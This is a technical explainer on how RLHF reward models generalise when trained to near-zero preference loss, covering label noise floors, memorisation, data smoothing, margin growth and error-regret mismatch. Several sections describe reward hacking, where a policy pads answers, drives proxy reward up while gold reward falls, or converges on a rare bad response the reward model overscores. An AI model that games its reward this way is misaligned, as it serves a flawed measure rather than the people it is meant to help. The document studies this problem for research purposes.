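# How reward models generalise when trained to near-zero preference loss

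## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what near-zero loss means

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers train it on human comparisons of AI responses so that it can score responses nobody has compared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model, and Lambert (2026) describes the three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the language model to follow requests, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. In this last step, the policy learns whatever raises the score, whether or not people would agree with the score.

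A large reward model trained for several passes over the same comparisons can match almost every label, including the mistaken ones, so its training loss falls close to zero. The meaning of a near-zero loss depends on how people produced the labels, how the loss works, and which new responses the model has to judge.

### From comparisons to preference pairs

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gathered several summaries of each Reddit post, including ones from the current policy, an earlier version of it and the original poster. Hired labelers saw two summaries at a time and picked the better one. Each choice produced a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the labeler preferred. The team released 64,832 of these pairs.

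Ranking several responses gives more comparison pairs than judging two at a time, for the same reading effort. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a team of about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

People often disagree about which response is better. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and labelers in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that even the researchers agreed on only 73% of comparisons of the Reddit summaries. Any large set of preference pairs therefore contains label noise, which means that some labels differ from the preference they are meant to record because of error, carelessness or disagreement.

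### The Bradley-Terry model and the preference loss

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model they have already fine-tuned. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small new layer that outputs one number. This layer typically takes as input the network's internal state at the last token (word fragment) of the response, by which point the network has processed the whole text.

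The labels record choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every item a positive strength and sets the probability that item A beats item B to A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as e^r, where r is the score, the probability becomes

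P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between the scores it gives two responses. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing without another score to compare it with. Training uses the margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score.

Training adjusts the network to maximise the probability of the observed labels. This is the same as minimising the preference loss, the average of log(1 + e^(−margin)) over preference pairs. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats.

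| Margin | Probability given to the labelled choice | Loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1% | 4.610 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 |

A reward model that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693 on that pair, the same as for a coin flip. Confident mistakes add far more loss than confident correct answers, so a single pair with a margin of −4.6 adds as much as 461 pairs at +4.6. The loss never quite reaches zero, and even after a pair is in the right order, training can still lower it a little by widening the margin, which raises the model's confidence.

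If the average loss is 0.01, the reward model ranks at most 1.4% of the training pairs in the opposite order to their labels, because each such pair has a loss of at least 0.693. If a quarter of the labels are mistaken, the model has therefore reproduced nearly all of the mistakes.

### The noise floor

Suppose that each label matches a fixed preference with probability p, and that nothing in the text reveals which labels are the exceptions. A predictor gives probability q to the response that really is preferred. Its expected loss on a new pair is

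−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The expected loss, −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), has derivative −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) with respect to the predicted probability q, which is zero only at q = p. A predictor therefore minimises its expected loss by predicting the true probability p, and the remaining loss, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), is the noise floor. For labels that match 75% of the time, the floor is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562 nats. At 90%, it is 0.325 nats.

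The best margin is also modest, at log(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 when p is 75% and 2.2 when it is 90%. Suppose a reward model puts every new pair in the right order but with a margin of 4.6. On labels that match 75% of the time, its expected loss is 0.75 × 0.010 + 0.25 × 4.610 = 1.16. That is about twice the floor and well above the 0.693 from a coin flip, even though no predictor could be more accurate. Loss on new pairs can therefore get much worse without any change in which response the reward model ranks higher.

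A training loss far below the floor means that the reward model has fitted particular labels. Chance alone cannot explain such a low loss, because with 30,000 pairs at 75%, luck typically moves the ideal predictor's average loss by only about 0.003. A better estimate of the underlying preference cannot explain it either, since the ideal predictor already uses the exact probabilities. For some pairs, the model has memorised the label, meaning that it predicts the label correctly only because that pair was in its training data. The training loss does not show how the model will order pairs it was not trained on.

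The loss floor is hard to estimate for real data. Agreement between two labelers differs from agreement with a fixed preference, because both labelers can err. If they err independently and equally often, 72.6% agreement means each matches the preference about 84% of the time, which puts the floor near 0.45. Noise also varies across pairs. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin flips, labels match the preference less often, 75% of the time, but the floor is lower, at 0.347. Both floors are more than thirty times a loss of 0.01, so the uncertainty hardly matters for a model trained to near-zero loss.

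### Why the first pass differs from later ones

An epoch is one full pass through the training data. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a small batch of pairs, then updates the network. During the first epoch, the program computes the loss on each batch before the network has trained on those pairs, so the training loss also measures performance on unseen data.

Blum, Kalai and Langford (1999), in *Beating the Hold-Out*, analysed this procedure under the name progressive validation. They showed that testing the model on each example before training on it estimates true error with the same standard error bounds as a held-out set of equal size. They also noted that error on examples the model has already trained on can be a very optimistic estimate. Microsoft's *online learning and sub linear debugging* adds the condition that the examples must be independent samples from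 the distribution on which the model will later be judged. Because the network keeps changing, an average over the whole first pass includes its weak early versions, so error on the last stretch of the pass best reflects the finished model.

Comparisons can fail to be independent even within a single pass over the data. In Ouyang and colleagues' dataset, the same response could appear in up to eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one list, the reward model overfitted before the pass was over. They fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, which improved validation accuracy and loss.

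From the second pass on, the network trains on labels it has already seen, and the loss falls abruptly. Howard and Whitaker (2023) report this in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, where they fine-tuned a language model on multiple-choice science questions. Training loss dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first pass and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second, and barely moved in between. They then trained for two passes without reshuffling, raising and lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) within each pass. In the second pass, the loss fell sharply on batches first seen at a high learning rate and rose on batches first seen at a low one. This pattern would be expected if the network recognised individual questions, but not if it were simply getting better at science questions.

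Their model was not a reward model, but reward models show a similar break. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained one on about 150,000 human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Training and validation performance moved almost together in the first pass through the data. After that, training performance kept rising while validation performance stalled and slipped slightly. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) found that memorisation rises steeply within the first few passes in language models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters. They measured word-for-word recall of training text, which is different from fitting a preference label, so their result is mainly evidence of how fast large networks can memorise.

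Observations like these are why reward models are commonly trained for only one pass, but the evidence is mixed. In one of Howard and Whitaker's runs, validation loss worsened in the final pass while validation accuracy kept improving, as one would expect if the model's margins were overconfident.

### Four meanings of generalisation

The least demanding test of a reward model uses new pairs from the same source, with the same kinds of prompts, the same response-writing models and the same pool of labelers. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of pairs kept out of training that the reward model orders as the label does. A careless split can leave the same prompt in both the training and held-out data. Ouyang and colleagues split theirs by customer. They also tested the reward model on new labelers, and accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labelers whose choices were in the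 training data and 69.6% on those of labelers left out.

New prompts are a harder test when they also cover new subject matter. Stiennon and colleagues trained their models on Reddit posts, tested them on news articles as well, and reported that the reward model generalised to new data sets.

A reward model may also have to judge responses from new models, whose style was not in its training data. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained reward models on a data set with responses from 21 language models. The strongest predictor of how well the reward models did on a pair was which model had written each response. A reward model that relies on recognising the style of a usual winner has little basis for judging responses from an unfamiliar model, and a held-out set drawn from the same 21 models would not reveal this weakness.

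Responses produced by optimising against the reward model are different again, because they are selected for their scores. The simplest method is best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one response in a thousand triggers a fault that earns it a very high score. The fault would barely affect the results of an ordinary held-out test, but best-of-1,000 would select a response that triggers it about 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can go further by changing the policy so that such responses become common. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the policy it started as. The penalty was partly meant to keep the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

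### Overfitting and reward hacking

A model overfits when it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on held-out data. Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, happens when optimising the policy keeps raising the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. The proxy reward is the trained reward model's score. The gold reward is the score from the standard that model is meant to match, which in experiments is often a larger reward model used in place of people. In Lambert's account, overfitting shows up when one task is measured on two sets of data, while in overoptimisation the measure itself is imperfect from the start.

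A reward model can be hacked even if it has not overfit. If labelers have a slight bias toward long answers, a reward model that learns their choices faithfully will do well on held-out pairs, but the policy will still learn to pad its answers. Hacking can also occur without preference labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. In a medical run, gold reward peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy reward kept climbing to 72%.

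A reward model can also overfit without being hacked. Doubling all of its scores can push its loss on new pairs far above the floor, but best-of-N still picks exactly the same responses. A high loss on new pairs therefore does not by itself show that best-of-N will pick worse responses. Doubling the scores would affect reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because larger scores make the penalty relatively weaker.

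The two problems can still make each other worse. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that an overfitted reward model may memorise shortcuts peculiar to its data set, which a policy can then exploit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, treat reward overfitting and reward overoptimisation as separate problems but trace both to comparisons that the data set covers too thinly. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against only one of them. Eventually, gains on that reward model no longer brought gains on the other. Such a gap suggests errors specific to one half of the data, but the test would miss any bias that both halves share, such as a preference for longer responses.

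A reward model can be trained on human comparisons until its preference loss is close to zero, far below the noise floor of its labels. Does it then order new pairs, responses to new prompts and responses from new models better or worse than the same model stopped earlier, and how does the answer change as the labels get noisier? When a policy is optimised against the closely fitted model's scores, does the gold reward end up lower than it would have with the model stopped earlier?

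## Theory: what fitting every label does to the scores

The theoretical case against near-zero loss starts from the many pairs of responses that appear only once in a preference data set. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two scores grows, whether or not the label is right, and there is no other label on that pair to limit that growth.

### One comparison and an infinite score gap

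Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses to one prompt. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 each have 0. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so response 1 beats either of the others with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. The data set compares responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 once. The reward model is a table with a separate score for each response.

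Response 1 wins about 731 of the thousand comparisons with response 2, so the loss is lowest when the gap between their scores is log(731/269), or about 1.0. A larger gap would raise the loss on the comparisons that response 1 lost. Chance typically moves the estimated gap by only about 0.07.

The single comparison has no such counterweight. If response 1 won, the loss on the pair shrinks as r₁ − r₃ grows and reaches zero only at infinity. If response 3 won, the same is true of r₃ − r₁. Fully minimising the loss therefore makes the gap infinite, with the right sign with probability 0.73 and the wrong sign with probability 0.27. When the sign is wrong, response 3 has the highest score, and a policy that only maximises the score always writes it. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes overfitting more generally to binary labels, which set a target probability of 1 that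 only an infinite score gap can reach.

In this example the average training loss stays near 0.58 nats, the noise floor, because no scores can fit a thousand contradictory labels on the same pair. Most human preference data lacks such repeats. When each pair appears only once, like the comparison of responses 1 and 3, a flexible enough model can drive the whole loss towards zero.

Theorem 2.2 in the same paper turns the example into a lower bound. For any number of comparisons n above 500, there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, fitting every label makes the reward model's expected loss on new pairs exceed that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, each comparison is between responses 1 and 3 with probability 1/n, and between responses 1 and 2 otherwise. The rare pair appears exactly once with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which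 is at least 0.36, and response 3 wins that comparison with probability above 0.26, so the product is about 0.09. The loss is also unbounded when response 1 wins, because response 3 would still win 27% of new comparisons between the two, so 0.09 is better read as the probability that the reward model wrongly ranks response 3 above response 1.

The theorem describes complete minimisation, but at a realistic stopping point the average loss may rise only slightly. Suppose n is 1,000 and training stops when the wrongly labelled pair has a margin of 4.6. The expected loss on a new comparison of responses 1 and 3 is then 3.37, far above the floor of 0.58. But such comparisons make up a thousandth of new pairs, so the average rises by only about 0.003. A policy that picks the highest score would still pick response 3. This risk grows with the number of responses that are compared only a few times.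 If ten responses with a true reward of 0 are each compared with response 1 once, at least one of them wins about 96% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues also give the standard result that the fully fitted scores converge to the true rewards if the chance of comparing each pair stays fixed while the data set grows without limit. The harm comes from thin coverage and from the table, which cannot use evidence about one response to score another. A neural network computes response 3's score from its text, so evidence about similar responses can offset an unlucky label, but the unlucky label can also distort their scores.

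### Iterative Data Smoothing

Stopping early keeps a single comparison from putting a response at the top of the table. Zhu and colleagues show that one gradient step from equal scores gives each response a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. If response 3 wins its only comparison, its difference is 1, while response 1, with 731 wins and 270 losses, has a difference of 461 and stays on top. However, scores after a single step may still be far from the true rewards.

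Their remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, continues training but revises the labels along the way. Each label starts at 1 for the response that the labeler preferred. On every pass, the method first updates the reward model using the current labels. It then computes the probability that the updated model gives to each labelled choice, and moves the label part of the way towards it:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × model's probability.

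The next pass uses the new labels. Zhu and colleagues set β to 0.7 for neural networks. If the model gives a labelled choice a probability of 60%, its label drops from 1 to 0.72, and the best margin becomes 0.94 instead of infinity. If the model gives it 90%, the label drops only to 0.93. The method softens a label more when the model gives it a lower probability, whereas ordinary label smoothing softens all labels equally.

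With suitable step sizes, the table's scores for often-compared pairs come to match the observed win rates before the labels have changed much. For rarely compared pairs, the labels fall towards one half before the scores have moved far, so the gap between the two scores stays small.

Training with this method still has to be stopped at some point. With unlimited data, the scores settle only when they are equal for all responses, so training for long enough would erase what the model had learned. For a pair compared once, solving the paper's equations gives a finite gap between the two scores, of about 0.4 if scores and labels move at the same rate and 3.4 if scores move a hundred times as fast. Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that can settle at the true rewards, but it overfitted and performed worse, so they suggested that large-sample theory may be a poor guide to practice.

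They tested Iterative Data Smoothing on tables with 10 or 20 responses and 60 comparisons. Ordinary fitting overfitted, but with smoothing the loss on new pairs kept falling until it converged. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons, replacing the human labels with ones drawn from a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, and smoothing again kept the test loss falling. They also restored the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) at the end of each pass, which may explain part of this stability.

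Zhu and colleagues also optimised policies against these reward models. With ordinary training, gold reward began to decline within a few thousand steps, but with smoothing it kept growing. On a second data set, of Reddit summaries, ordinary training hardly reduced test accuracy, yet the policies still differed significantly in reward. These results favour smoothing, but they don't show how training a reward model to near-zero loss affects a policy. For each method, they used the reward model at its lowest evaluation loss, so the ordinary reward model was already an early-stopped one.

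### Score inflation and the largest-margin solution

A slightly more realistic reward model computes each score as a weighted sum of a response's features, as the final layer of a neural reward model does. Minimising the preference loss is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The training pairs are separable if some set of weights puts every pair in its labelled order. In that case no finite weights minimise the loss, because doubling the weights that separate the pairs always lowers it.

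Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where gradient descent goes in this situation. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets. The vector ŵ points in the largest-margin direction: among all weights of a given length, those in this direction make the smallest training margin as large as possible. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the direction approaches its limit only as 1/log t. Late in training, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the optimiser is "increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction".

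The rotation happens because a pair's contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−margin) once margins are large. A pair with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a margin of 10, so the pairs with the smallest margins eventually determine the direction of the weights almost entirely. In preference data, these pairs probably include many mistaken labels, since a label that contradicts the general pattern is harder to fit.

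Growth in the weights lowers the loss without improving the order of any responses. Suppose that a reward model puts every training pair in its labelled order with a margin of 2. On held-out pairs, it agrees with 75% of the labels, and its margins are again 2 in size. Multiplying every score by a constant has these effects:

| Scores multiplied by | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
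|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.018 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 2.000 | 75% |

The training loss falls almost 400-fold, although every response keeps its rank. A lower training loss can therefore come from better ordering or just from larger scores. Held-out accuracy helps to distinguish the two, as does dividing all the scores by whichever constant gives the lowest held-out loss. In every row of the table, this division brings the margins down to 1.1 and the held-out loss to 0.562, which shows that the three sets of scores contain the same information.

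Real networks can show both effects at once. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Between passes 50 and 4,000, training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend using validation error instead of validation loss to decide when to stop. However, validation error had already fallen to 9.1% by pass 400, when training loss was 0.002. The remaining 3,600 passes lowered it by only 0.2 percentage points. The researchers had added no label noise to the data.

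With more features than examples, infinitely many directions fit every label, and some generalise badly. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points to standard error bounds under which predictors with large margins do well on new data, which is a reason to expect the largest-margin direction to generalise. Mistaken labels weaken this argument, because fitting them reduces the margin relative to the length of the model's weights.

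It is also unclear how far the theorem carries over to reward models. *Position* (2026) describes an extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. In their experiments, margins kept growing after training error reached zero, even after adjusting for the size of the weights. The transformers behind language models are not strictly homogeneous. Soudry and colleagues also found that Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, settled on a different direction from gradient descent. Score inflation does not depend on these details, because scaling up the scores lowers the loss on any set of correctly ordered pairs.

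### When fitting wrong labels does little harm

The largest-margin solution fits every label, including wrong ones, but it can still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting. The usual explanation treats each training example as a signal shared with other examples plus a random part of its own. In a space with far more dimensions than examples, these random parts are nearly perpendicular to each other. A model can then use an example's random part to fit its wrong label while barely changing the output on other examples. For n examples in p dimensions, the total effect on the output for a new example scales roughly as √(n/p), so it is small when p is much larger than n.

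Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, studied the case where p is only a fixed multiple of n. They assumed two classes with opposite signals, random Gaussian variation in each example, and labels that flip with a fixed probability. The error of the fully fitted linear classifier goes to zero as the data grow if no labels are flipped, but with flips its error on clean labels stays above a positive constant however many examples there are. If training stops at the right moment within the first pass, the error goes to zero even with flips.

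The constant in the proof is at most 2.3% and shrinks as p/n grows, so the theorem establishes a lasting error but not necessarily a large one. Other researchers had already proved that overfitting can be benign even with flipped labels when p far exceeds n.

Wen and colleagues found a similar pattern in image networks. They flipped between 10% and 60% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained for 200 passes. Validation accuracy rose and then dropped sharply, and it dropped more steeply when more labels were flipped. With 20% of the labels flipped, making the network up to four times as wide improved its final accuracy but hardly changed its accuracy at the best stopping point. Wider networks therefore lost less accuracy by fitting the wrong labels, but stopping early still worked at least as well.

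A reward model with 7 billion parameters trained on 150,000 preference pairs has about 47,000 parameters per pair. That ratio looks favourable, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how the number of parameters in a linear model relates to the number in a neural network. A developer who trains only the final layer, on perhaps 4,096 features, has far fewer parameters than pairs, and such a model usually cannot fit all the noisy labels.

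Preference data meets the other conditions poorly. The random parts of different examples should be unrelated, but two responses to one prompt share much of their content, and ranked data reuses the same response in several pairs. The signal should be strong, but many pairs contain responses of similar quality. Label flips should be equally likely for every pair, but Sun and colleagues assume, more plausibly, that labelers err more often when two responses are close in quality. Fitting these errors may do little harm, because it mostly reorders responses of nearly equal quality. A bias that many labelers share, such as a preference for longer answers, is not random, so the model will learn it as part of the signal.

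A limited search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no proof of benign overfitting for pairwise preferences. The closest result is in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025). They analyse methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using changes in the policy's log-probabilities as scores. They assume that examples cluster around two well-separated directions and that labels flip at random, and prove that, with enough data, error on new pairs stays near zero until the flip rate approaches one half.

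The theorem covers only a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. In that period the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones, and the model has not yet fitted individual mistakes. Im and Li chose this setting because developers often stop training early to avoid overfitting. Their result suggests that early-stopped models will tolerate noise, but it does not guarantee this for a model trained to near-zero loss.

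### Why rare cases may need memorising

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes the stronger claim that close fitting can be necessary. It models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare. Preference data plausibly has this shape, with many prompts about everyday writing and a few about subjects such as maritime law or medieval music. Many subpopulations appear exactly once in a data set of n examples. From that one example, a learner cannot tell whether the subpopulation will make up about 1/n of future cases or almost none. Learning the label helps if the subpopulation comes up again and does little harm if it does not, so the best strategy is to fit all such examples.

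Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least

best achievable error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples it fails to fit),

where τ depends on how common the rare subpopulations are. In his numerical example there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then one of a kind, and each one left unfitted adds at least 0.47/n to the error. A learner that does not fit them ends up about 7 percentage points worse than the best achievable error, which is about 15% with ten equally common classes.

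Label noise reduces the benefit of fitting every label. Feldman multiplies the added error from leaving an example unfitted by κ, the margin by which the observed label is more likely to be right than any alternative. If a two-way preference label is right 75% of the time and nothing else in the data bears on it, κ is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, so the added error is halved. When a subpopulation has many other examples, the model can learn the right label from them, so memorising a mistaken one is unnecessary and can be harmful. Fitting every label may then no longer be the best strategy. Feldman notes that most machine learning benchmarks have little label noise, but this is not true of human preferences.

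*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text supported Feldman's theory, but that memorising errors can hurt when noise is high. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. For a reward model, any such benefit depends on what the network uses to fit a pair. If it scores a response higher because the legal citation is correct, that should help with other legal questions, whereas a label memorised through an odd phrase will not help with anything else.

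Feldman's argument also concerns only which answer the model predicts, not how confident it is. By that standard, a margin of 0.1 fits a preference label as well as a margin of 10. If labels are right 75% of the time, the margin that minimises expected loss still leaves a loss of 0.288 on each pair where the model agrees with the label. The need to learn from rare cases is therefore no reason to push the loss close to zero.

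This helps to reconcile Feldman with Zhu and colleagues, who want the model to disregard a lone comparison. If nothing else is known about two responses, their one label is the best predictor of which will win next time. A policy instead searches many responses for the highest score. This search favours responses that won a lone comparison by luck, and the larger their score margins, the more easily they outrank responses with much better evidence behind them.

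### What guarantees for neural reward models assume

Several papers prove that neural reward models can learn the true reward from comparisons. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response the model scores highest instead of the best one. The main term in their bound shrinks with the number of comparisons N as

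N^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α))).

Here d is the number of input features, β measures how smooth the true reward is, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear people's preferences are. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, a network whose size depends on N, and enough comparisons linking the possible responses.

Preference data fails the last condition most plainly. Sun and colleagues point out that N responses usually come with only N/2 comparisons, because each response appears in a single pair. Estimating a separate score for each response takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 300,000 responses that is nearly 4 million, ignoring constant factors, but the data set would contain only 150,000. Luo and colleagues measure coverage by treating responses as points and comparisons as links between them. If every response appears in only one pair, no pair is linked to any other, so the coverage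 measure is zero and the bound becomes infinite. Rankings of several responses connect the responses to one prompt but leave different prompts unconnected.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a positive result for noisy labels when every response in a chosen set is compared with every other and scored by its share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, this design would cover 774 responses. Their experiments used up to 300,000 separate pairs, yet policies optimised against the resulting neural reward models still improved with more data much as the theory predicted. Evidently, what the networks learned from some responses carried over to others, which cannot happen with a table of scores.

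A smoothness assumption allows such sharing. Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a known set of features and that the true reward varies smoothly with them, so similar responses deserve similar scores. This seems reasonable for tone or level of detail. It is less convincing for a mathematical proof, where one wrong sign changes the value of the response but hardly changes its text.

Even when the reward is smooth, the bound depends heavily on the number of features. Llama language models, for example, can represent a text with 4,096 features. With that many features, β equal to 2 and perfectly clear preferences, the factor above is 0.994 for 150,000 comparisons, so the data improve the bound by less than 1%. With the 10 features Luo and colleagues used in their simulations, the factor is 0.18. The bound is informative for language only if the reward depends on few features, which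 the theorem does not assume.

Luo and colleagues require clear preferences, meaning that on most prompts the best response beats each alternative with a probability well away from one half. This requirement can still be met when many labels are wrong. Labels that were right 84% of the time on every pair would meet it, but a data set in which half the pairs were close to coin flips would not. In their simulations, regret rose as they replaced more of the preferences with near coin flips.

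The guarantees also limit the size of the network. Luo and colleagues trained networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters on 16,384 simulated comparisons. Regret fell as the networks grew, stayed low over a broad range of sizes, then rose again. Wen and colleagues found instead that wider networks were less affected by noise. The difference may come from the inputs, since images leave much more room to isolate a wrong label than 10 features do. Developers rarely choose a reward model's size to suit the number of comparisons, because they start from an existing language model.

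The limit on network size separates these guarantees from training to near-zero loss. Luo and colleagues' proof bounds the model's excess loss on new pairs by the sum of two terms. The first is the error that remains because the network cannot represent the true reward exactly, and the second is twice the largest gap between training loss and expected loss for any network of the chosen size. Suppose the noise floor is 0.45 nats and a reward model reaches a training loss of 0.01. Its expected loss on new pairs is at least 0.45, so the gap is at least 0.44 and the bound on excess loss is at least 0.88. Assigning each label a 50% chance gives an excess loss of only 0.24, so the proof cannot rule out that a model fitted this closely has a higher loss on new pairs than guessing.

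## Theory: why low preference loss does not guarantee a good policy

A reward model that closely fits its training data may have a high loss on new pairs, but even one with a very low loss on new pairs can lead to a bad policy. Expected loss is an average over the pairs that appear in the data, but optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, however rarely they appeared.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) and a post summarising it define a policy's regret as how far its true reward falls short of the best policy's, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. The best policy therefore has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has a low error on its data but leads to a policy with high regret.

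### A rare mistake

Suppose a bad response appears in 0.1% of pairs, and the reward model scores it 5 points above every alternative. Labelers always reject it, so each of these pairs has a margin of −5 and a loss of 5.007. These pairs add 0.001 × 5.007, or about 0.005 nats, to the expected loss. Yet a policy that maximises the score produces the bad response every time, and if no response is worse, the policy's regret is 1.

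The mistake lowers held-out accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. On 10,000 held-out pairs with labels that match the true preference 75% of the time, accuracy typically varies by about 0.4 points by chance, and the average loss by about 0.005. Around ten of those pairs would contain the bad response, so a developer who read the most confident errors might find the mistake.

### How small the error would have to be

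Fluri and colleagues measure a reward model's error as the average absolute difference between its score and the true reward, divided by the true reward's range. They call a data distribution safe, for a given error limit ε and regret limit L, if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. The distribution is therefore unsafe if even one of these reward models leads to a policy with regret of L or more, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

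Their first, positive result is that if every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data, then for any regret limit there is an error limit low enough to make the distribution safe. As the permitted error shrinks, the reward model has to match the true reward even on the rarest responses, and eventually any policy that maximises its scores also does well under the true reward.

The distribution is certain to be safe if

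ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L.

Here R is the true reward for one step, J is a policy's total reward, γ is the discount on later steps, and D is the data distribution. The product of the terms in γ, J and R is at most 0.71, so the condition requires an error below 0.71 × L × the probability of the rarest response in D. Fluri and colleagues show that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

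With 1,000 equally common responses and a regret limit of 0.1, the error has to be below 0.00007. The limit on error is much stricter for language. A 100-token response from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10^−470, and no held-out test could confirm an error that small.

### What a fixed error permits

Developers are more likely to settle for some achievable error ε and ask whether the data are good enough. Fluri and colleagues prove that a data distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least L and its responses make up less than ε of the data. A reward model can be correct everywhere except on those responses and give them the highest reward. Its average error stays below ε because the responses are so rare, but the bad policy is optimal for that reward model.

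In the example above, the bad response makes up 0.05% of individual responses, since each pair contains two responses. The data are therefore unsafe at any error tolerance above 0.05%.

Collecting more comparisons of that response would fix this fault, but others may remain. If there are at least 1/ε policies with regret of L or more, and no two of them ever write the same response, then every data distribution is unsafe. Probabilities add up to 1, so the responses of at least one of these policies must have a total probability of ε or less. If ε is 1%, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues suggest that there could be this many policies that give harmful answers, because the same answer can be written in many languages or styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

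These results concern errors in the reward itself, but they also apply to preference data. The paper shows that a low reward error implies a low value for many common training losses, so the failing reward models would also have low values on those losses.

### Holding the policy near its starting point

RLHF normally adds a KL penalty, which changes the calculation. If the penalty has weight β, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to

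starting probability × e^(score/β).

Suppose that the starting policy writes the bad response 0.05% of the time, and that all other responses have equal scores, 5 points lower. The optimised policy then writes it this often:

| Penalty weight β | Share of responses that are bad |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, the KL penalty limits how often the policy writes the bad response, but halving β to 0.5 is enough to make the policy write it most of the time. Even a policy that always writes the bad response has a KL divergence of only log(2,000), or 7.6 nats, from its starting point. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) measured divergences of 27 to 69 nats for summarisation policies trained on preference data.

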